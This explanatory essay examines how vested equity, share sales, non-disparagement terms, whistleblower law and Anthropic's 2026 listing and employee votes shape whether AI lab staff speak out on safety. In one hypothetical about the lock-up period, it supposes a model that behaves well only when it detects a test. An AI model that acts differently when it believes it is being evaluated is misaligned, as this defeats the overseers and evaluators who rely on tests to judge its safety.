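OpenAI's message of 23 May freed hundreds of people at once from a financial penalty for speaking out. The reasons for the change were unrelated to their individual opinions. If the penalty had been holding back criticism, criticism should have increased afterwards.

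On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that Kokotajlo helped to organise. They argued that labs have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that as long as government oversight is weak, the labs' own staff are among the few people who can hold them to account. They considered ordinary whistleblower protection inadequate because it focuses on illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

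The 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked labs to accept four principles. The first was that a company should neither ban criticism about risks nor retaliate for it "by hindering any vested economic benefit". "Hindering" is broad enough to include keeping someone out of a share sale. The other three were an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, a culture of open criticism, and protection for people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. William Saunders, who signed the letter, wrote in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that the principles should work without requiring anyone to trust the company.

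Seven former OpenAI employees signed, two of them anonymously, and Kokotajlo had never accepted the exit terms. That is very few if 500 people had just regained their freedom to speak. Perhaps most of them had no strong criticism of OpenAI, in which case the threat had silenced fewer people than its opponents feared. They may also have doubted the company's promise, or still felt bound by confidentiality. AIWI found only five people who had publicly confirmed their release. Even the increase in criticism may be due more to Piper's reports than to the releases, since the reports drew wide attention to the subject and led the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig to offer Kokotajlo free legal help.

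All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. The only current employee to give his name was Neel Nanda, who still leads a team at DeepMind. DeepMind staff can sell their vested stock without the company's help, so we would expect this pattern if control over share sales kept people quiet. But this is one man's decision, and OpenAI's staff also had their jobs to worry about.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

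In July 2024 the dispute reached the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares, including those in private companies. One or more anonymous whistleblowers had filed a complaint about OpenAI's agreements, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The complaint relied partly on an SEC rule against impeding anyone from reporting a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI could therefore have broken the rule even if it never carried out a threat.

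The whistleblowers' lawyers listed four violations, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024). The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. Staff needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities. They had to keep the agreements secret, and they had to give up the rewards Congress had created for whistleblowers. The lawyers asked for fines even if OpenAI had already corrected its documents.

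None of the four directly concerned vested equity. The SEC's rule protects reports to the SEC about securities violations, so it would have given little protection to a researcher who wanted to warn the public about a dangerous model, no matter how much money she stood to lose.

Senator Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI how many employees since 2023 had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) noted that OpenAI had cited its employee handbook, which allowed reports to the government, and asked whether the handbook or a person's signed agreement would prevail if they conflicted. Nobody has disclosed whether the SEC acted on the complaint.

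### Anthropic's severance agreements

Users of LessWrong then discussed whether Anthropic, which many people regarded as the more careful company, had similar terms. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, afterwards acknowledged that Anthropic had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He wrote that this conflicted with the company's mission and that it had been removing the terms since 1 June. People who had signed were now free to disclose that. According to AIWI, McCandlish also said that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements.

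McCandlish stressed that Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity. This matters because a departing engineer who turns down $100,000 in severance for her silence is no worse off than when she resigned, but if the lab threatens her $1.7 million in vested units, refusing could cost her most of her savings. The threat also costs the company nothing, whereas buying silence from 500 people at $100,000 each would cost $50 million, so a lab that has to pay for silence will probably seek it less often.

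An offer of severance can still keep information from the public, particularly if the agreement is secret. Outsiders who noticed that former Anthropic staff rarely criticised the company could not have known whether those staff were content or had accepted money. According to AIWI, by January 2026 Anthropic was the only lab to receive full marks from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, for stating explicitly that its agreements could not prevent reports about safety. OpenAI and Google each received seven out of ten, and Meta and xAI received zero.

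### Whether the law protects earned equity

A lab can change its policy again, and its staff may not find out until they leave. AIWI quotes the legal publication Lawfare as saying that OpenAI's promises "did not change the underlying legal reality" that had allowed the company to propose the terms. Since then, California has passed a law that restricts such terms in some cases.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier labs from making or enforcing contracts that prevent certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger or penalize them for doing so. A clause that cancelled an employee's units because she made such a report would seem to break this rule, but the law does not mention equity, so a court might have to decide.

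Its protection is also narrow. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. It would not have helped Kokotajlo keep his units while he criticised OpenAI in public. It also does not clearly cover former employees, although a lab has the most control over people's equity after they leave.

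AIWI notes that an employee covered by SB 53 needs only a reasonable belief in the danger to be protected, and that a court can order the company to stop retaliating before the case is over. An early order could matter a great deal to someone excluded from a tender offer, because the offer may close within weeks.

Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further, but it has not become law. The bill would protect former employees as well as current ones, according to Whistleblower Network News. AIWI explains that it would also override agreements that forbid protected reports, and would let people take their cases to federal court instead of private arbitration. Its remedies include twice the pay a person has lost. That works well for lost salary, but a dismissed engineer whose equity units were cancelled would have to argue that they count as pay, and show what they were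 worth when nobody could trade them.

European law deals with threats most clearly. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive bans all retaliation, expressly including threats and financial loss, and covers former staff. Workers cannot sign these rights away. Since August 2026 the directive has applied to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act, and it even protects a worker who goes to the press if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. A threat to cancel her vested units over such a report should therefore be illegal, although the directive does not mention equity either. The main limitation is that the report must concern a breach of EU law. The protection may also be of little use to staff in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

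Suppose a lab in San Francisco orders an engineer to connect its model to a rival's network. California's general labour law protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal acts, so the lab could not lawfully punish her for refusing to hack. That law also protects reports of suspected crimes, so it would cover her if she reported the plan to the attorney general. SB 53 might not, because her job is to build systems rather than assess their risks. She would find it harder to prove retaliation if the lab left her out of a share sale two years after she had left.

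## 2024–2026: larger share sales and what cash changes

A lab's power to leave someone out of a share sale matters more as the sales get bigger, and they grew much bigger after 2024. According to Mascarenhas's *OpenAI Employees Have Cashed Out $3 Billion in Shares*, current and former OpenAI staff had sold nearly $3 billion of equity since 2021 by the time the company was trying to raise $40 billion. In October 2025 they sold more than twice that in a single offer. Hundreds of people received millions of dollars in cash, which should have made it easier for them to refuse an order or resign. But most of them still held shares, and OpenAI decided when they could sell more.

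### From SoftBank's offer to OpenAI's buyback

The tender offer that Altman's dismissal had interrupted ended in March 2024, and OpenAI then told staff that it would try to hold one roughly every year, CNBC reported. In December the Japanese investment group SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of staff equity at $210 a share, which valued OpenAI at $157 billion. About 400 current and former employees qualified, according to Goldman. The offer was limited to people who had received their equity more than two years earlier, which ruled out almost everyone who had joined since the launch of ChatGPT. Each could sell up to $10 million of equity.

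The offer kept OpenAI's June promise of equal treatment for former staff only in a narrow sense. Everyone could sell up to $10 million, but if people wanted to sell more than SoftBank would buy, former employees could count on selling only $2 million. An engineer with $10 million of eligible shares who resigned a month before the offer might have had to keep $8 million of them until a later sale.

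OpenAI first planned to let staff sell $6 billion of equity in the 2025 sale, but had raised the amount to $10.3 billion by the time it presented the offer to them on 3 September, according to CNBC's *OpenAI boosts size of secondary share sale to $10.3 billion* (2025). The sale closed about a month later at a valuation of $500 billion. Staff sold about $6.6 billion to investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Abu Dhabi's MGX, Ghaffary reported in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX* (2025).

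More than 600 people sold shares, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million, according to The Currency's *How a job at OpenAI became the greatest lottery ticket of the AI boom*. OpenAI had tripled the limit from $10 million because investors asked it to, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires who each cashed out the cap*. Those 75 received about $2.25 billion, a third of the total, and the others averaged roughly $8 million each.

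Press accounts disagree about who could sell. Fortune (2025) reported in August that sellers needed two years at the company, whereas CNBC reported in September that they needed to have held their shares for two years. Someone who left after 18 months and kept her shares could sell only under the rule CNBC reported, while a long-serving engineer could sell recently granted shares only under the one Fortune reported. CNBC is probably right, since it was reporting on the day staff received the offer, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly closes new $6.6B secondary sale at $500B valuation* (2025) described the same rule.

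In August 2026 OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from its staff, at a valuation of $852 billion, according to HRKatha's *OpenAI buys back $7 billion in employee shares at $852 billion valuation* (2026). A company that buys the shares with its own money has even more control over the sale, because it does not have to agree terms with outside investors.

Anthropic arranged a staff share sale in early 2026. It planned to let some employees sell at a valuation of at least $350 billion while it raised more than $20 billion in new funding, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Staff sold fewer shares than investors wanted to buy. By June, staff at the two companies had cashed out a combined $14 billion, according to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026).

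These sums are huge for the people who received them but small compared with what staff still owned. The shares sold in October 2025 amounted to 1.3% of OpenAI. If current and former employees held a fifth of the company at the time, they sold about a fifteenth of their holdings.

### Why staff kept shares they could have sold

In October 2025, OpenAI's staff sold $3.7 billion less in shares than the $10.3 billion they were allowed to sell. A person familiar with the sale told Ghaffary that the shortfall could be a sign of confidence in the company's long-term prospects. That inference is fair only if investors would have bought the full amount. It is safer at Anthropic, where investors wanted more shares than they got.

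Even then, confidence that the shares will rise is different from confidence that the company will behave well. An engineer could keep her shares because she expects her lab to dominate the industry and the shares to rise, even if she thinks that dominance would be a disaster. We also can't infer much about the confidence of the 75 people who reached the $30 million limit at OpenAI, since they may have wanted to sell more.

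Tax gives staff another reason to keep their shares. A high earner in California can owe more than a third of a long-term gain in federal and state tax. The shares of OpenAI's earliest holders had risen more than a hundredfold, so nearly everything they received from a sale was taxable. But owners who wait will usually owe the tax eventually, so tax explains delaying a sale better than it explains never selling.

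Tax explains gifts of shares even better. Some people who had reached the limit put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, which are investment accounts for later gifts to charity. According to Tech Brew, the donor can deduct the gift from her taxable income and avoid capital gains tax on the shares. If she gives $1 million of old shares, the charity gets the full amount, but it may get only $650,000 if she sells them first and gives what is left after tax.

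Staff may also have been waiting for a stock-market listing, which would let them sell as much as they liked once the lock-up ended. This probably mattered more at Anthropic, which filed for a listing about four months after Bloomberg's report on the staff sale, whereas OpenAI was still negotiating its restructuring when its offer closed. Anthropic employees who waited did very well. *Anthropic*, a research note for the data company PitchBook (Rolfes, 2026), gives the company's valuation by June as $965 billion. This was nearly three times the valuation in the staff sale, although each share rose by less because Anthropic had issued new ones.

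An employee who is waiting for a listing has a strong reason to dislike a safety scandal or a halt to training before then. Someone who keeps her shares for tax reasons can wait for the price to recover. If the people who keep their shares are mainly those who expect the price to rise, each sale leaves optimists with a larger fraction of the shares that staff still hold. This would be a selection effect like the one that occurs when hopeful engineers accept pay in stock, but among people who already work at the lab.

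### New stock, faster vesting and bonuses for staying

A few weeks after the October 2025 sale, OpenAI's restructuring turned profit units into uncapped ordinary stock. This also changed how staff could expect to be paid, because a share, unlike a unit, is part-ownership of a company that can list on a stock exchange. Until OpenAI listed, staff still needed it to arrange their sales, so the conversion raised their potential gains without giving them more freedom to sell.

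OpenAI made leaving early less costly when it dropped its vesting cliff. If Ruth's lab had done the same, and her shares had vested evenly from the start, she could have resigned after eleven months with 11,000 shares, worth $550,000 at their starting price. A new hire who discovers something alarming in her first year no longer has to choose between speaking up at once and waiting for her first anniversary. But under a two-year holding rule like OpenAI's, she would still have to wait a long time to sell the shares she kept.

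Labs were also competing for researchers. Ghaffary reported that in 2025 Meta was offering people from OpenAI and other leading labs pay packages worth more than $100 million. Such an offer makes a researcher less dependent on her employer, because she can quarrel with her managers and still expect to be rich. But it mostly helps her move to another lab, where she will receive another large grant of stock that vests over several years.

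In August 2025, OpenAI promised special bonuses to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, worth millions of dollars for those in greatest demand. It spread the payments over two years, and employees had to stay to collect them. An employee who resigned over a project six months into that period would have given up most of her bonus, even if all her shares had vested.

### One engineer before and after a sale

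Suppose Owen, an engineer who joined a lab early, has $20 million of vested shares, $10 million of unvested shares and $500,000 in savings. The lab holds a tender offer and he sells $10 million of his vested shares. He pays a third in tax and keeps $6.7 million. His family spends $250,000 a year.

| | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | $0.5 million | $7.2 million |
| Vested shares | $20 million | $10 million |
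| Unvested shares | $10 million | $10 million |
| Years his savings would last | 2 | 29 |
| Loss if he resigns | $10 million | $10 million |
| Loss if a safety halt cuts the share price by a third | $10 million | $6.7 million |

The sale makes Owen's family secure, but it reduces his financial interest in the share price by only a third. He would still lose the same number of unvested shares if he resigned, although he can now afford to.

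Cash does more to reduce his fear of a catastrophic loss. Suppose Owen believes that the lab should abandon its main project for safety reasons, and that doing so would have a 5% chance of making its shares worthless. The sale lowers his average loss from that risk from $1.5 million to $1 million, but it raises what he would have left in the worst case from $500,000 to $7.2 million. If losing half his wealth would hurt him about the same however rich he was, he would pay up to $5.7 million to remove the risk before the sale, but only about $1.8 million after it.

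A rise in the share price can quickly undo the sale's effect on Owen's financial stake in the lab. OpenAI raised $122 billion in the funding round that valued it at $852 billion, according to The Decoder. If the $852 billion includes the new money, the existing shares were worth $730 billion, or 46% more than in October 2025. At that rate, Owen's remaining $20 million of shares would grow to about $29 million, nearly as much as he held before the sale. But he would still have his $7.2 million and could still pay his bills if he resigned.

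### What cash makes easier

The best argument for share sales is that people with savings can afford to act on their convictions. Few people would risk most of their wealth to stay free to speak, as Daniel Kokotajlo did. Many more might if they already had several million dollars in the bank. A decisive action would need the consent of some ordinary people as well as unusually brave ones.

Cash could also make refusal easier for the employees whose refusal would matter most. The people who qualified for these sales had been at the lab for years or had left it, and long-serving engineers are often the hardest to replace. If several of them refused to prepare a model for an attack on a rival, a lab in a hurry could not easily go ahead.

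Selling also lets people diversify their wealth. An engineer who puts her proceeds into a fund that owns shares in thousands of companies has something to lose if her lab seriously damages the rest of the economy. Owning shares in a competitor has a similar effect, because a person with a stake in both companies would gain less if one put the other out of business. Goldman pointed out that three of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, had left OpenAI in 2021 and seemed to qualify for its December 2024 sale if they still owned OpenAI shares.

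The roughly 600 people who sold OpenAI shares in October 2025 cannot have included most of its staff, because the company already had more than 2,000 employees in December 2024 and some of the sellers no longer worked there. The sales also did little to change the incentives of OpenAI's richest insiders, since a $30 million sale would reduce Greg Brockman's stake by only a thousandth.

Rich employees may also leave quietly instead of objecting. Owen could retire, start a company or work for a charity, and the lab would then replace him with someone who had a large unvested grant and no cash from a share sale. So a lab could make hundreds of employees financially independent while most of the people working there at any given time are not.

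Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has reportedly worried about keeping staff committed to its mission when there is so much money to be made. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company has been asking job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that he told the company he would not be happy.

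The question may put off people who care only about money, but it is a weak test of everyone else. Fore reports that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on coaching to get hired. A coach can easily tell them what Anthropic hopes to hear. Even an honest candidate is guessing how she would feel about losing a fortune she doesn't yet have. And the candidate who admitted he would be unhappy might still support the decision, since people often accept losses they dislike.

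### The company's hold over sellers

Regular sales can make employees more reluctant to leave. An engineer who doesn't know whether her lab will ever hold another tender offer might value $10 million of unvested shares at $5 million, because she may wait years to spend the money. If the lab starts buying shares every year, she might value them at $9 million. Resigning would then cost her $4 million more by her own estimate, even though the official share price hasn't changed. Ghaffary similarly writes that the October 2025 sale could encourage staff to stay and turn down Meta's offers.

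A limit on how much each person can sell adds to this effect. An employee with $90 million of vested shares and a $30 million limit needs at least three sales to sell them all, even if the price never rises. OpenAI's last three large sales closed about ten months apart. If she leaves after the first sale, she has to trust the company to treat her fairly in the next two.

Former OpenAI employees had reason to doubt that it would. In June 2024 its exit papers still required anyone who wanted to sell to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI", CNBC reported. One former employee asked the company whether it would exclude people from sales under any circumstances, because he did not yet feel safe from "retaliation against us via our vested equity". OpenAI, which decided who was eligible, said it had offered all eligible current and former employees a chance to sell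 at the same price, whatever they had signed and wherever they now worked.

OpenAI has controlled gifts of shares as well as sales. According to CNBC, it told staff that it would probably open donation rounds only to current employees and might not hold any more. It then let no one donate for years, which frustrated current and former staff, before opening a round to both groups, Field reported in *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*. During those years, an employee who wanted to give up her financial interest in the company for reasons of conscience would have struggled to do so.

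An upcoming share sale can keep staff quiet even if nobody threatens them. Suppose an engineer has doubts about a project in July and expects to be able to sell $10 million of shares in August. She may decide to wait until September to raise them because she doesn't want to risk a quarrel affecting her place in the sale. The delay may do little harm if the project is an ordinary product, but a decisive action could be over by September.

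If employees reason this way, objections and resignations should be rare in the weeks before a sale and more common just after it. OpenAI's records could show whether that happened. But the pattern would not prove that people had kept quiet about safety, because anyone planning to leave for other reasons would also wait for the money.

The two-year holding rule offers a better test. An engineer who received her first shares in September 2023 could sell some of them in the 2025 offer, while a colleague who joined the same team two months later could not. OpenAI could compare employees on either side of the cutoff by counting how many raised formal concerns, refused a task or resigned in the ten months before its August 2026 buyback. It would have to account for the jump in its valuation in late 2023, which probably gave the later group less valuable grants. If the sellers resigned more often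 but raised no more concerns than their colleagues, that would suggest cash had helped people leave without making those who stayed more willing to object.

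## 2026: Anthropic's listing, donation matches and employee votes

OpenAI's staff can sell shares only when the company arranges a sale. Anthropic's staff will soon be able to sell theirs on Nasdaq, where the company listed in November 2026. On 18 November Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had suggested to investors, and the offering raised a record $81.3 billion, as Canelakes reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that staff had not yet earned or paid for. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day, closed at $97.17, and had fallen to $87.64 by the following Monday.

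### Who holds the $232 billion

Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held equity worth a combined $232 billion, according to Compton's *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (2026). The figure comes from two numbers in the final prospectus, both given in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). Staff held options on 1.774 billion shares, as well as 1.027 billion restricted stock units, each of which becomes a share once its holder has worked at the company long enough.

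(1.774 billion + 1.027 billion) × $83 = $232.5 billion

Staff could not have collected that much. They would first have had to pay about $5.2 billion to exercise their options, an average of $2.91 a share, and then pay tax. None of the restricted stock units in the total had met their vesting condition by 19 November, so staff would have lost at least $85 billion, more than a third of the total, if everyone had resigned.

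In other ways the total is too low. It counts only options and unvested units, not shares that staff already owned, including the roughly 240 million that each of the seven co-founders holds. Some of the options may also belong to people who have left Anthropic, and the figure of 5,300 does not include them.

The average holding was $43.9 million per employee, far more than most of them have. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, quotes estimates by Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and that 600 early employees held more than $100 million. If these are right, the median employee had perhaps a little over $10 million, about a quarter of the average. The estimates come from a model, since Anthropic published only the totals, but we would expect this pattern at a company that granted its first employees options when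 its shares were nearly worthless.

The 600 probably include many of the long-serving engineers whom the company would find hardest to replace in a decisive action.

### What a $10 fall costs

A $10 fall from the offer price is a 12% drop. The table shows the pre-tax loss this would cause for holdings of different sizes.

| Value at $83 a share | Number of shares | Loss from a $10 fall |
|---|---|---|
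| $1 million | 12,000 | $120,000 |
| $10 million | 120,000 | $1.2 million |
| $43.9 million (the average) | 529,000 | $5.3 million |
| $100 million | 1.2 million | $12 million |
| $19.9 billion (one co-founder) | 240 million | $2.4 billion |

Suppose Lena, an Anthropic engineer, has 120,000 vested shares. The price fell by $8.26 on the second day of trading, so she would have lost nearly $1 million on paper. The price fell again on the Monday, although the Nasdaq rose by about 6% that day. With swings like these, she would struggle to tell how much of a $10 fall was due to a safety decision and how much to ordinary trading.

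She can now look up the value of her shares at any time. Before the listing, she had to wait months for a funding round or a staff sale. If Anthropic's staff react to the share price as Google's did in Cowgill and Zitzewitz's study, their trust in their leaders will now rise and fall slightly with it. The effect at Google was small, but the fall in Anthropic's shares on their second day was about four times a typical daily move in Google's.

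It is hard to predict how much a safety decision would move Anthropic's share price. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that safeguards against the theft of its models had delayed frontier training by more than a month, and warned that safety measures might hold back its revenue. The shares still closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, so investors don't seem to have minded the delay much.

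A long halt in training would be different. Anthropic has about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments, nearly all for computing, due in the year from 30 September 2026, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. It would owe that money whether or not it was training anything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the registration statement Anthropic filed in October, reports the company's view that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve its own AI. Investors who accept this would probably treat a year without training as a disaster. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety so that it would sound like a normal company. If he is right, shareholders may be less prepared for a long halt than they should be.

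### The lock-ups

Lena can't sell any of her shares yet. Most holders agreed to a lock-up of up to 180 days. It ends on 17 May 2027 at the latest and could end sooner, after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. Canelakes cites an Associated Press report that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring. The co-founders have to wait up to 365 days, or until the company reports its third-quarter 2027 results, but they may be able to sell some shares at around the 180-day mark.

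Zinner reported that existing shareholders sold about $2 billion of stock in the offering. Even if all the sellers had been employees, that would be less than 1% of the value of the staff's awards. When Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying its next training run, nearly all of its staff's wealth in the company was still locked up.

Whether people who cannot sell their shares will resist a decision that lowers the price depends on when the price falls and whether it recovers. Suppose that in January Lena discovers that a new model behaves well only when it detects a test, and she expects her report to cut the share price by $20. If the shares regain the $20 by May, the report costs her nothing, because she could not have sold them before then. If she makes the same discovery in late April, the price will fall just as she is about to sell, and her shares will be worth $2.4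 million less. She could wait for a recovery, but it may not come, and she may already have agreed to buy a house.

Staff should therefore be most tempted to keep quiet in the last few weeks of the lock-up. The co-founders would be tempted again in the autumn of 2027.

American law weakens this temptation for someone in Lena's position. Employees may not trade on important information that the public lacks, so she could face prosecution if she hid the flaw in April and sold shares in May. But the law does little to deter a colleague who only vaguely suspects a problem with the model and puts off the test until June. He has no finding to hide, and he may sincerely believe that he is busy with other work.

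Anthropic could help by encouraging staff to schedule their share sales in advance. US rules allow an employee to adopt a plan to sell set amounts on set dates, as long as she has no important secret information when she adopts it. If Lena's shares will be sold in equal parts over two years, she gains much less by delaying one awkward report for a month.

Once the lock-up ends, Anthropic will no longer be able to stop a critic from selling shares, as OpenAI still can. If Lena resigns in protest in the summer of 2027 and tells a newspaper why, she can sell her vested shares through any broker, so a threat to exclude her from share sales, like the one an OpenAI employee received in 2024, would have no effect. She would still forfeit her unvested shares, and Anthropic could still sue her for revealing its secrets.

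### Staff at the other labs

OpenAI had not listed when Anthropic did. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) called Anthropic the first major AI lab to go public, although SpaceX, which owns xAI, had listed in June.

A listing would let OpenAI's staff sell their shares freely too, but only after a lock-up. OpenAI's leaders might also have to make difficult safety decisions in the months before the listing, when thousands of employees would be hoping nothing went wrong.

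DeepMind's staff, who could already sell their Alphabet shares, also have an indirect stake in Anthropic. Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic's outstanding stock after the offering, according to Zinner, a stake worth well over $100 billion. If DeepMind disabled Anthropic's models, Alphabet's shareholders, including DeepMind's engineers, would lose much of that money. The engineers therefore have a small financial reason to oppose decisive action against Anthropic that they would not have if the target were OpenAI.

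### What the donation match does to an employee's interest

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme for giving shares to charity. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by a longer-serving employee, and one for each pledged by a newer employee. Canelakes quotes an estimate by TechCrunch that staff had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would bring roughly $53 billion in matching shares at a price of $95. That is an average of 2.3 matching shares for each one pledged, which implies that about two-thirds of the pledged stock came from longer-serving employees.

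An employee who gives away shares may still care about their price. Suppose Lena pledges 40,000 of her 120,000 shares to a charity and keeps the other 80,000.

| | No pledge | With a 1-for-1 match | With a 3-for-1 match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Lena keeps | 120,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Shares for her charity | 0 | 80,000 | 160,000 |
| Lena's loss from a $10 fall | $1.2 million | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
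| The charity's loss from a $10 fall | $0 | $0.8 million | $1.6 million |

A pledge that she keeps removes her private gain from 40,000 shares. But the charity now gains when the price rises, and with the 3-for-1 match it gains twice as much as she does. Whether the pledge makes her care less about the price depends on how much she cares about the charity. Let *w* be the value she places on a dollar for the charity compared with a dollar for herself, and *m* the number of shares that the company adds for each one she pledges. Pledging weakens her interest in the share price only if

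*w* × (1 + *m*) < 1

With a 3-for-1 match, pledging makes her care less about the share price only if she values a dollar for the charity at less than 25 cents. She would then have little reason to pledge, because she would give up $83 to send the charity $332 that she values at less than $83. If she pledges because she thinks the good the money will do is worth the sacrifice, she will care about the share price at least as much as before.

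People also pledge to get a tax deduction or because their colleagues have. Someone who gave mainly for those reasons might well lose interest in what happened to the shares afterwards. For donors who care about the causes they fund, though, the match ties what they want more closely to Anthropic's success.

Suppose Lena gives to a malaria charity that can save a child's life for $5,000. A $10 fall in the share price would cost the charity $1.6 million, enough to save 320 children. She might be ashamed to oppose a safety delay to protect her own wealth, but she could oppose it for the children's sake with a clear conscience and argue openly against it at a staff meeting. In that respect, wanting to do good could distort her judgment more than greed would, because neither she nor her colleagues would be on guard against it.

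If an employee's gift is meant to help prevent an AI catastrophe, a rise in the share price that came from taking more risks would partly defeat its purpose. She might still persuade herself that the extra money for safety research justified those risks. Staff donations to groups that monitor AI companies would create another problem, because the budgets of Anthropic's critics would then depend on Anthropic's share price.

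A charity can break this link by selling the shares as soon as the lock-up allows and investing the money elsewhere. Donors may not insist on this, especially if they expect the price to rise. Many gifts will go first to donor-advised funds, which could keep the shares for years. Canelakes notes that these funds have no minimum yearly payout.

As a group, staff have pledged less than a tenth of their private interest in the company. At $95 a share, $23 billion is about 242 million shares, less than 9% of the number in their options and unvested units. Some individuals have probably pledged a far larger proportion.

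Researchers could use the donation match to study whether charitable interests affect judgment. Employees who pledge may already have been more cautious or more generous than their colleagues, so it would prove little if they raised more safety concerns. A fairer comparison would be between employees who joined just before the match terms became less generous and those who joined just after, because the first group has a stronger incentive to pledge for reasons unrelated to their opinions.

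Anthropic has also given 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, to a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline, which TechCrunch reported was the offer price. If the shares reached $124.50 and the board made the addition, the fund would grow from about $70 billion to nearly $150 billion. Employees who care about what the fund might do have a reason to hope for that growth even if they pledge nothing themselves.

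### The founders' pledges

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has said they will give away 80% of their equity. These gifts would be worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to an Associated Press calculation. Anthropic estimates that, together with the company's fund and employees' gifts, they would put roughly 20% of its shares towards public benefit, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Approval to Put 5% of Shares in Public Benefit Fund* (2026).

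In its registration statement, Anthropic calls the founders' donation pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. A $10 fall in the share price would cost a founder $2.4 billion, or about $480 million if the founder keeps the pledge. Because each founder can decide later, the full $2.4 billion is the safer measure of a founder's financial interest today.

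Arguably, neither figure matters much. A founder who gave away 80% would still have about $4 billion, and it is hard to think of anything a person could buy with $20 billion but not with $4 billion. Ambition, rivalry and belief in the company's plan probably influence the founders more than money does now. Money matters more to Lena, because $1.2 million may decide whether she can retire early.

Anthropic's founders could give away 98% of their stock and still hold a majority of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. They jointly own a company that holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of those votes but no claim on profits. Founders who gave away that much would be well placed to make a decision that was right but ruinous for shareholders, because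 they would have the votes and little money to lose. They would also be accountable to almost none of the company's investors.

### Votes for employees

On the cover page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would issue a new type of voting share, Class E, to all employees except the co-founders. Class E shares have no economic rights, so they pay no dividends and do not gain value when the company does. They carry votes "only on certain limited matters", which Anthropic does not name on that page.

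Commentators' accounts of these matters agree only in part. In September, before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) carried a report that staff would cast tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) describes them as votes on "specified protections". Mowshowitz, whose account is the most specific, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic.

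Overruling the trust would be a large power, because the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders' Class F share is enough to elect the other three. Mowshowitz's reading also fits the report about breaking ties. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders cannot agree, their share follows the vote of ordinary shareholders. The founders therefore don't need employees to settle a dispute among themselves, and the staff's votes are more likely to be used in a dispute between the founders and the trust.

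The LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that before the listing, Anthropic's charter gave other shareholders no way to override the trust. The post suggests that the trust agreement, which is not public, probably let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders now need support from employees.

If the directors chosen by the trust dismissed Dario Amodei or ordered a year-long halt to training, and the other founders wanted to reverse the decision, Anthropic's employees could decide the matter by voting and stay in their jobs. The dispute would otherwise be much like OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, when employees had no vote and won by threatening to leave.

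A ballot has some advantages over an open letter. If it is secret, nobody has to worry about what colleagues or managers will think. If every employee has an equal vote, the 600 richest would make up only about a ninth of the electorate, even if all of them still work there. People who disagree with the majority could say so without resigning, and the public would learn how many there were.

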